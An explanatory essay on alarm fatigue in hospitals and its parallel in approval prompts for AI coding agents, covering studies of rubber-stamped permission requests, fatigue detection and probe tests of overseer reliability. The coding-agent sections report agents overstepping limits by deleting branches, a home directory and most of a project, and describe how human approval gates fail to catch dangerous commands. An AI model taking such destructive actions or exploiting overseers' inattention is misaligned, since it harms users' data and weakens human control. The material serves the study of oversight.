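Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recount this case and show how it could happen. Over 31 days, they recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco, 2,558,760 in all, including silent text messages. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurses with research training reviewed 12,671 alarms warning of six serious heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth could set off a false alarm.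 Even correct alarms often required no action. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Measured shares of false alarms differ a lot between hospitals. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that 66.3% of 1,216 alarms were false, and cites other studies that found 44.8% and 93.6%. Some of the difference probably comes from definitions, because an alarm can be correct and still useless. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, therefore classified alarms as valid if they described the patient's state correctly, and as actionable if they also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. On a general ward of a children's hospital, 38.9% of alarms were valid, but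 only 1.0% were actionable. In intensive care, 75.6% were valid and 12.9% were actionable. The actionable share is the relevant one for a nurse deciding whether to leave one child and check on another.

Bonafide and colleagues used video to measure how long 36 nurses took to respond when an alarm sounded in a room without staff. They grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the estimated response time rose from 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms to 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and to 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 11.5 and then 15.6 minutes. In the raw ward data, however, the median response was quickest after 80 or more alarms, at 8.3 minutes, but a quarter of the responses in that group took 57.6 minutes or longer, compared with 17.8 minutes in the group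 with the fewest alarms. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were, so some of these nurses may have been slow because they were busy.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records of on-screen written alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

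Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians disregard alerts: overload, in which they receive too much information to pick out what matters, and desensitisation, in which an alert is most effective when new and becomes less so with exposure. The results favoured overload, but not from the amount of work, since clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. About a quarter of all reminders were such repeats.

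These figures compare different clinicians rather than the same clinician on busy and quiet days, so those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If the relation is causal, one more would increase the number of reminders by 31% but reduce the acceptance rate by 30%, so the clinician would act on about 8% fewer reminders in total.

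The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But clinicians who already receive thousands of alerts a year may be too desensitised to show much further decline. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which doctors' responses to a new alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

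### Whether "fatigue" is the right word

*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) describes alarm fatigue as a desensitisation with many causes, associated with late, inadequate or absent responses. This is broader than the word *fatigue*, which suggests that a tired person needs rest. But people may also ignore alarms because they have correctly learned that the alarms are useless, a possibility that neither the word nor the definition easily covers.

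The best evidence for learning comes from a second, larger study by Bonafide's group, which filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They responded fastest to lethal heart rhythms. Bonafide concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. Nurses who had become numb to the sound would not have responded so much faster to actionable alarms. Nurses with less than a year of experience also responded faster than their colleagues, which would make sense if it takes time to learn which alarms can be ignored.

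In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians rejected 87.9% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had rejected it the first time, and 51.9% if they had accepted it. Clinicians clicking at random would not have been so consistent. Many of the rejections may have been medically sound, because clinicians often know things about a patient that are not in the computer.

Tiredness still affects how quickly people respond. In the Philadelphia study, nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of the shift. In a survey of intensive care staff in São Paulo, *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026), 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response. But a clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the alerts at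 their hospital caused no fatigue because they were so ineffective that nobody relied on them.

"Fatigue" is probably the wrong word for much of the decline in how hospital staff respond to alarms. Rest will not restore a nurse's response to an alarm that is right once in a hundred times, but removing bad alarms should. The evidence for this needs careful interpretation. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists rejected 93% of drug alerts before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The share would have fallen even if no pharmacist had changed their behaviour, because they would have rejected the alerts that were removed.

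Learning to ignore alarms can be reasonable on average and still lead to a death. A nurse can safely skip the useless alarms only if the important ones differ in some way the nurse can notice, such as the sound, the patient's history or the time since surgery. If a real emergency produces the same beep as a loose electrode and no other cue separates them, even a skilled nurse cannot tell which alarm matters. Some staff also disable alarms, which prevents them from responding even to the important ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review that covers 48 studies of alerting, found mainly negative effects in 30 of them and describes hospitals where staff deliberately disabled alarms because earlier experience had exhausted them.

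### Approval prompts in coding agents

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs software on its user's computer. Until recently, it asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The post also describes mistakes that agents had made inside the company. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

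An approval gate of this kind is an alarm with almost no selectivity. It goes off for a whole class of actions, regardless of each action's risk, so the share of prompts that concern something dangerous is hardly higher than the share of dangerous actions in the agent's work. The hospital evidence suggests that people will learn to approve the prompts without checking them.

By August 2026, users approved 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous. Anthropic contrasts it with how users respond to plans, the agent's outlines of what it intends to do, which they reject 39% of the time. The contrast shows that the same people read and object when they have something meaningful to judge. But a user may reject a plan because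 a different design would be better, so the 39% measures engagement more than detection of danger.

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent. At some point in each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, which Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

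The average tester did slightly worse than the tired helper in the earlier worked example, who was never worth asking. Late in a session, the testers' answers may have contained almost no information. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands about that often and rejected 5% of dangerous ones, an approval would lower the probability that a command was dangerous only from 1% to 0.98%.

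Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of this failure, since about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session also approved it. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", may not have understood the command, or may not have cared about files that were not theirs.

The last possibility limits how far the result applies to real work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, and developers are more relaxed when they know an agent can do no lasting damage. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 82.2% of those who answered the permission questions were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. People guarding their own company's code might do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and being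 evaluated usually makes people more careful.

The decline from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people at different points in their sessions, rather than the same people over time. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the late group or how often testers refused harmless commands. Without the second number, it is unclear whether the late testers were worse at recognising danger, more reluctant to refuse, or not looking. The company was also arguing for its own automatic check. Even so, catching one clear danger in seven is so inadequate that the true rate in real work could be several times higher and still be poor.

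### Fewer prompts did not mean better decisions

If people missed an agent's unauthorized actions only because they received too many prompts, those who received fewer should catch more. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a relevant experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. The second group left the decisions to an automatic reviewer. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something or spending money.

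The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average, but the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who judged every action (roughly 40% against 60%, from Yan's counts). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent still needed their approval for many actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, people had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically. The groups differed in several ways besides the number of prompts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of prompting less. It does show that a person can approve too much in a session of about eleven prompts, well before being worn down by 50.

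Even the weaker of these two groups did much better than Anthropic's testers. The everyday tasks and plain descriptions of each action could help explain the gap. The share of bad actions, seven in 18, may also matter, because it is far higher than any developer sees in ordinary work. People who keep finding something to refuse have a reason to keep reading. In vigilance experiments, practice with frequent signals similarly helped people continue to detect rare ones.

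### What practitioners do with the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because people were reporting their own carelessness. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked similar. A third interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver, a reason unrelated to the number of prompts.

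Like the nurses, these practitioners try to be selective. Of them, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. They may not succeed, because a developer may have only a line of code and a file name to go on, whereas nurses often have a patient's history.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. The researchers collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files or could be made to do so. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrating it. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which in a command also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. Of the reports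 of harm or attacks that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

User review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 31 of them, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script shows the script's name but not what its code will do. Even an alert, rested reviewer would approve it. In signal detection terms, the prompt limits the reviewer's sensitivity, and taking a break or being stricter would not raise it much.

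In 80 of the 105 reports, with some overlap, users had let actions run without individual approval, often by switching to "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). One user turned off an agent's protection against deleting files so that it could clear up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Public reports over-represent disasters, so these numbers don't measure how often agents cause damage or how much riskier it is to work without prompts. But the people in these cases had often stopped reviewing altogether, as hospital staff do when they disable an alarm.

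Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

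Salerno and colleagues warn against taking these choices, or the long run of approvals that usually comes before them, as evidence of what a user wants, because the user may click "allow" out of habit, tiredness or a need to meet a deadline. An agent that treated each click as a considered preference would learn to ask less often about the actions its user had stopped checking.

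## Estimating fatigue and attention from sensors and schedules

A click on "approve" looks the same in a log whether or not the person read the request, so a system can try to estimate how alert the person is. It can use sensors that record the eyes, brain, heart or hands, or it can calculate an estimate from the person's sleep and working hours. Both methods are indirect. For example, a sensor records a physical sign such as a drooping eyelid, software infers sleepiness or distraction from it, and the system must then estimate how much less likely the person is to answer correctly.

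### The usual yardstick

Researchers mostly check these estimates against the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), a reaction test for sleep loss. A session usually lasts ten minutes, and the timer starts at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds (Abe, 2025, *Forecasting psychomotor vigilance test performance from facial videos*). Researchers call a response slower than half a second a lapse.

The PVT is highly sensitive to lost sleep, and studies have linked its scores to driving and to Go/No-Go tasks, in which people respond to most items but must hold back on a few. Go/No-Go tasks are closer to the work of approving an AI agent's actions. However, a PVT score does not measure a person's hit rate, because people with fast or slow reactions can judge a command well or badly. The test also interrupts the person's work, and even the three-minute version takes longer than most requests. A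 working system therefore needs another signal that predicts the score.

### Eyelids and gaze

The most thoroughly tested signal is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that a person's eyes are more than 80% closed. According to Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, Wierwille and colleagues introduced it in 1994 to detect drowsy drivers. Four years later, Dinges and colleagues kept ten adults awake for 42 hours and found that PERCLOS tracked their PVT lapses more closely than brain waves or blinks did. PERCLOS also came first in laboratory studies with 9 and 24 participants, although one heart-rate measure did about as well in some comparisons. It predicts poor responses to sounds as well as to pictures, so it measures more than whether a person can see the screen.

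PERCLOS does less well outside simple reaction tests. In driving simulators, blink duration, steering patterns or brain waves often detected drowsiness better. A simulator study of 41 people found no change in PERCLOS after they had lost two or four hours of sleep, which is more common among workers than losing a whole night.

The result can also depend on the device. Researchers have counted an eye as closed when it was less than 20%, 25% or 30% open, and have taken from 2 to 120 readings a second. One group measured eye closure in 22 young adults with two devices at once. After a sleepless night, one device showed a clear increase, but the other, which took three readings a second, showed no effect.

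Gaze tracking uses cameras to estimate where a person is looking from the positions of their head and eyes. Gaze can change within a second and may have nothing to do with tiredness. A coding tool could use it to check whether a user's eyes had passed over a command before the user approved it, but not whether the user had understood the command.

### Brain waves, heartbeats and steering

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Fast beta waves tend to be stronger when a person is actively working on something, and slower alpha and theta waves when the person is relaxed or drowsy. A common engagement index combines them:

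beta power / (alpha power + theta power).

EEG can be more informative than a camera. In an overnight simulator study of 16 adults described by Abe, a classifier using brain waves and electrical signals from the eyes predicted both how sleepy people felt and how much they wandered in their lane better than three PERCLOS devices did. But few office workers would wear electrodes all day for a software agent that asks them questions.

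Heart rate is easier to record. In *On-Road Detection of Driver Fatigue and Drowsiness during Medium-Distance Journeys*, Salvati, d'Amore and colleagues (2021) estimated drowsiness from small variations in the time between heartbeats. They validated the method against PERCLOS, which has errors of its own, so the two measures could agree and both be wrong. These variations also change with mental workload, so a change may not show whether the person is tired or just busy.

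Control inputs, such as steering, pedal pressure and lane position, come directly from the task. In a study of 72 drivers that Abe cites, an algorithm that used steering angle detected drowsy lane departures better than PERCLOS did. The steering signal disappears once the car steers itself, although the driver may still need to take over. People who supervise AI agents make few control movements between requests, so there is little to record apart from their answers.

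### Forecasts from sleep and the clock

Some fatigue forecasts need no sensors. Most of these derive from the two-process model of sleep. Borbély (2022) recounts the model's origins in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*. The first process is a pressure to sleep that builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The second is a daily rhythm that continues regardless of when the person last slept.

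If H₀ is the pressure at the start of a period and t the number of hours since then, the pressure H is

H = 1 − (1 − H₀)e^(−t/18.2) while awake, and

H = H₀e^(−t/4.2) while asleep.

The pressure runs from 0 to 1. *Mathematical Models for Sleep-Wake Dynamics* (Skeldon, Dijk and Derks, 2013) gives these equations and the two time constants, 18.2 and 4.2 hours. The full model also has two thresholds at which a person falls asleep and wakes up, but a forecast does not need them if the hours of sleep are known.

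To get sleepiness, B, *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* subtracts the daily rhythm, C, from the pressure:

B = H − 0.133C.

In young adults, the rhythm reaches its lowest point at about 6 a.m., according to *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (Skeldon and Dijk, 2025). For a rough calculation, C can be a smooth wave that rises from −1 at 6 a.m. to 1 at 6 p.m. Someone who always sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. wakes with a pressure of 0.093. Eight hours later, at 3 p.m., the pressure is 1 − 0.907e^(−8/18.2), or 0.42, and sleepiness is 0.32. The table shows what happens if this person stays up all night.

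| Time | Hours awake | Pressure (H) | Rhythm (C) | Sleepiness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. | 8 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 11 p.m. | 16 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 6 a.m. | 23 | 0.74 | −1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 p.m. the next day | 32 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The person is sleepier at 6 a.m. than at 3 p.m. that day, even though by 3 p.m. they have been awake nine hours longer. If a robot's question can wait, it would do better to ask that afternoon, and better still to ask after the person has slept.

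These numbers are relative, so a sleepiness of 0.88 does not mean an 88% chance of a mistake. The time constants came from a study of eight people. The two processes also do not simply add up, since Borbély describes an experiment in which the daily rhythm of waking vanished when sleep pressure was high. Repeated short nights are a more practical problem. If the person in the table starts sleeping only five hours a night, the equations give a pressure on waking that levels off at about 0.22 within two or three days. Real people keep getting worse, so later models add slower processes to account for long-term sleep loss.

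### Fatigue models for crews

Airlines and armed forces use such models to compare rosters before anyone works them. SAFTE, developed for the US Army and Air Force, adds sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, and produces an "effectiveness" score. Its British counterpart, SAFE, was developed from research for the Ministry of Defence on pilots who flew for nine days in a row. SAFE takes duty times, airports and rest periods as inputs.

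The measured accuracy of these models depends on what their predictions are compared with. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of fatigue in pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, describes data from 324 airline pilots in which SAFE's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with how tired the pilots felt, but only 0.57 with their reaction times. The model also overestimated fatigue in the morning and underestimated it in the evening. SAFTE did worse with aircrew in Brazil, according to *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*. Its average effectiveness score was about 97.8% for crew who gave the lowest of seven fatigue ratings and still about 93.7% for those who gave the highest, so an airline that relied on the score alone would have missed many people who felt exhausted.

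NASA researchers ran a harder test by objectively measuring the same people over several weeks. Flynn-Evans, Kirkley and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions during 45 days*, studied 20 astronaut-like volunteers in a simulated space mission. The volunteers could sleep for five hours on weeknights and eight at weekends, and took a five-minute PVT five times a day on 15 of the days. Four of them stopped after 20 days because of a hurricane. The researchers compared the results with predictions from SAFTE and three other models, after rescaling each model's output to fit the data.

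All four models followed the group's average quite well, but for individuals the correlation between predicted and actual lapses was only 0.10 to 0.18, so even the best model explained about 3% of the variation in a person's lapses. After eight-hour nights, the correlations were too close to zero to be statistically significant. Some volunteers performed steadily throughout, while others were badly impaired within the first week. Flynn-Evans and colleagues recommend using these models to choose between schedules, but not to decide whether a particular person is fit for duty. A robot that used them to decide whether to ask a particular nurse for help at 4 a.m. would be judging one person's fitness.

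### Fitting a forecast to one person

Fatigue models can forecast a person's performance more accurately by using that person's own test results than by relying on averages alone. In a method that Van Dongen and colleagues introduced in 2007, the model starts with the average person's parameters and a range of plausible values around them, then updates its estimate after each psychomotor vigilance test (PVT). If someone lapses much more than expected after a short night, the model raises its estimate of how strongly lost sleep affects that person and predicts worse performance in its next forecast.

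A US Army research group's unified model of performance combines past PVT scores with records of sleep and caffeine. *2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness* (Reifman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a public version for planning sleep and caffeine, and a related phone app gives users personal caffeine schedules. The drawback is that users have to keep taking the PVT.

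Subramaniyan and colleagues replaced the test with a video of the face. According to Abe's commentary, they kept 26 people awake for 62 hours and analysed the first 42 hours. Every three hours, the participants took a five-minute PVT and were then briefly recorded. Software estimated each person's mean reaction time from one minute of video, and PERCLOS was the most useful feature. The unified model then used that estimate to forecast later performance. These forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based on the group's average PVT scores, but less accurate than forecasts based on the person's actual scores. The result is promising for machines that already have a camera pointed at the user, but the participants were rested people kept awake in a laboratory. Ordinary workers with mild, irregular sleep loss would probably be harder to predict.

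### Driver monitoring in cars

Cars are by far the largest use of this technology. Since 7 July 2026, every new passenger car and van in the European Union has needed a system that warns distracted drivers (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). EU law already required a separate drowsiness warning. In March 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation on distraction warnings that follows the EU's (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

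The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) define distraction by gaze. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks down towards places like the lap, footwell or central display for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The warning must be visible and include a sound or vibration. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The system must not identify the driver.

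Many manufacturers also want points from Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring and covers more driver states than the law does.

| Driver's state | Sign that the car must detect |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road of 3 to 4 seconds |
| Repeated short distraction | Looks away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 |
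| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

For full points, the car must also change its own behaviour. If the driver is distracted or impaired, its collision warning or automatic braking has to start at least 200 milliseconds earlier, which is nearly three metres of travel at 50 km/h. If the driver is attentive, the car should hold back or even suppress its lane-keeping warnings, so that good drivers receive fewer useless alarms. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop or slow to less than 10 km/h. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the car stops because its helper has become unavailable, rather than finishing the journey alone.

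False warnings are a serious problem because drowsiness is rare. If a driver is drowsy 2% of the time, and a detector catches 80% of drowsy minutes but flags 5% of alert ones, only about a quarter of its warnings will be correct. The EU rules require manufacturers to minimise false warnings, and under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a car can lose its points if drivers find the system seriously unacceptable on the road.

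The evidence that monitoring improves driving is thinner than the rules might suggest. Eye closure increased after night shifts among 27 nurses driving on real roads, but did not change in a test-track study of 16 night-shift workers. Simulator studies have had conflicting results on whether PERCLOS is related to crashes. In Abe's review, the best evidence of a practical benefit is a trial by Dinges and colleagues with professional truck drivers on ordinary roads. When the drivers received feedback on their alertness, they drove better at night and slept more on their days off. The feedback combined PERCLOS, lane-keeping and PVT scores, so the trial does not show which part helped. Because the trial measured driving and sleep, it also does not show whether monitoring prevents crashes. Testing that would require comparing crash rates in similar cars with and without monitoring.

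### Automation that responds to engagement

A machine can also use its estimate to change how much work the person has. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), at NASA, built such a system to compare several EEG indices of engagement. A computer calculated an index while a person worked on a task, and used it to switch the task between manual and automatic control.

Under negative feedback, the computer gave the person manual control when engagement fell and took it back when engagement rose. If an index really measures engagement, this should keep the index fairly stable. Under positive feedback, the computer did the opposite, which should make the index unstable. The ratio of beta power to alpha plus theta power best fit this pattern. The method is clever because nobody has to say how engaged they feel. But it shows only that the index responds to the switch between modes, and some of that response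 could come from the physical activity of manual control.

In a follow-up experiment, people kept a cursor on target better under negative feedback than under positive feedback, and the effects did not change systematically over three 16-minute trials. *A Bio-Cybernetic System for Adaptive Automation* also reports that such a loop could moderate people's engagement and responded to increases in workload. These experiments suggest that the loop can work, but positive feedback is a weak comparison because it gives people less to do just as they lose interest. A designer would want to know whether the loop does better than a fixed schedule of manual and automatic periods.

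Later work moved towards more realistic tasks. *Evaluation of an EEG-workload model in the Aegis simulation environment* (Berka and colleagues, 2005) tested an EEG measure of workload on five people in a simulated naval command centre. Berka and colleagues described this as a first step towards a closed loop. Five people are too few to show how well the measure would work across a crew. Today's cars apply the idea much more widely, but they use a camera instead of electrodes and brake earlier instead of switching to manual control.

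Pope's loop gave a disengaged person more to do, which may be right for someone who is bored but wrong for someone who is exhausted. Self-driving features can also cause disengagement. In a simulator study of 89 drivers, automated driving increased eye closure more than manual driving did, especially among tired drivers. A daytime study on real roads did not find this effect. An agent that took over more work whenever its overseer seemed drowsy might therefore make the overseer drowsier.

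### New people, sleepy feelings and wandering minds

A detector that works well for one group can fail for another. In a test-track study that Abe describes, 29 hours without sleep increased PERCLOS in 16 young adults but not in 17 people aged 50 to 65. The older drivers still wandered more in their lane, but a system that relied on PERCLOS would have rated them as rested. Euro NCAP requires manufacturers to show that their systems work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, and for eyes that open from 6 to 12 millimetres. The EU's basic spot check needs only one test driver, who by default has no glasses or beard.

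Researchers can miss this problem if the same people appear in both the training and test data, because the software may learn what each person looks like when tired. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* is a recent attempt to build a detector that works on people outside its training data. Another approach is to compare each person with their own rested state. In a study of 12 people who stayed awake for 26 hours on two occasions, PERCLOS was more consistent between occasions than heart rate, brain waves or PVT scores, so a personal baseline may remain useful for some time.

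Many detectors also learn from people's ratings of their own sleepiness. Euro NCAP sets its limit for drowsiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 to 9. These ratings are easy to collect, but they measure how sleepy people feel rather than how well they perform. In the NASA study, reaction times became slower over the mission while the volunteers' fatigue ratings showed no steady change. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* found that most people who were short of sleep for many days were only partly aware of their impairment. Software trained on their ratings would underestimate it too. It is still worth asking helpers whether they are too tired to answer, because a "yes" is informative, though a "no" is weak evidence that they are fit.

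The hardest failure to detect is mind-wandering in a person who is awake and looking at the right place. Abe warns that PERCLOS may miss inattention unrelated to falling asleep. Gaze tracking has the same weakness, and the EU rules allow carmakers to look for mental distraction but do not require it. Laboratory studies of long watches suggest that such lapses cause much of the decline in detection. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were presumably awake, and most had probably glanced at the prompt. A system has good reason not to rely on approval from someone whose eyes have been closed for three seconds, but it can tell very little from open eyes about whether the person has understood the request.

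## Estimating reliability from a helper's answers

A camera can show that a user is awake, but the user's answers are better evidence of how often the user is right. An AI agent seldom finds out which answers were right, so it can include some questions whose answers it already knows.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Probe items are test cases with known answers, placed among real ones to measure the performance of the person who handles them. Airports have the most experience with them. Many airport X-ray machines use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine immediately shows whether it had added a fake. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the fake image. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One Year Later*, trace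 it to Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and industrial inspection.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these tests at a European airport, where 728 screeners saw almost 1.2 million fakes. To check whether catching fakes predicts catching real weapons, they used 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their bags. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fakes was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fakes. A screener who catches 90% of fakes will therefore probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats, but the scores still separate better screeners from worse ones.

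A score on a handful of fakes mostly reflects luck, partly because some fakes are much easier than others. Psychologists measure a test's consistency by the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If this share is r, a test k times as long should have a share of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

This formula fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, 93 fakes per screener were enough for a share of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison. A share of 0.9, which is preferable when the result affects someone's job, needed 357. By the last half-year, the requirements had doubled to 189 and 728, because most screeners caught nearly all the fakes, so their scores hardly differed. They may have become better at the job or just learned to recognize the images.

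The average screener saw 345 fakes in half a year, so collecting results on 100 takes seven or eight weeks. That is fast enough to identify a weak screener but much too slow to identify a tired one. Researchers can study fatigue by pooling data from many screeners. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of high workload and then declined faster. But a supervisor would need results on nearly 4,000 fakes from each period, or about 11 years of work at this airport's rate, to show with reasonable confidence that one screener's hit rate had dropped from 0.90 to 0.88.

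The airport's scores also leave out false alarms, so a screener could get a perfect score by stopping every bag. Buser and colleagues could not count every real bag that screeners stopped as a false alarm, because many contained prohibited items such as oversized bottles of liquid. Measuring a false-alarm rate requires harmless probes as well as dangerous ones. Some systems for checked luggage can provide both, because they show complete, prepared images of bags instead of adding a weapon to the image of a passenger's own bag. In an earlier comparison, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), scores from checked luggage were also more consistent than scores from cabin bags.

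### Gold questions and planted errors

Companies that pay many people online to label data also use probes, which they call gold questions. A worker who gets many of them wrong is probably not trying. Larlus, Perronnin and colleagues point out that this method usually assumes an honest worker would get them all right, which is false when the task is hard. Gold questions can also miss people who begin well and then decline, as the attention checks in CIFAR-10H did with nine annotators.

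Probes can improve the work they measure. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested several standard methods for getting workers to draw more accurate boxes around objects in pictures. The only one that helped was openly marked gold questions that periodically gave workers feedback on their accuracy. Refined versions improved the boxes by 7%. The fake threats shown to airport screeners are also meant to reduce misses, because people miss more threats when they rarely see one. For the same reason, a hit rate measured with frequent probes may be higher than the person's hit rate without them.

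Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving overseers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's altered permission prompt was a probe of this kind, but each tester got only one, which was too few to tell which testers were reliable.

### From a score to an estimate

A system can express what it knows about a helper's hit rate as a Beta distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) treats all values as equally likely. Each probe that the person catches adds one to the first number, and each miss adds one to the second. If the person catches 14 of 20, the distribution becomes Beta(15, 7). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), here 15/22 or 0.68, and its standard deviation is

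√{ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]},

here 0.097. There is a 95% probability that the true hit rate is between 0.48 and 0.85.

In the earlier worked example with a potential harm of 100, asking was worthwhile if the helper's hit rate was above about 0.60. After 14 catches in 20, the probability that the hit rate exceeds 0.60 is about 80%, so asking is the better choice, but there is still about a 20% chance that the hit rate is too low to justify it. With 140 catches in 200, the interval would narrow to between 0.63 and 0.76, entirely above the threshold.

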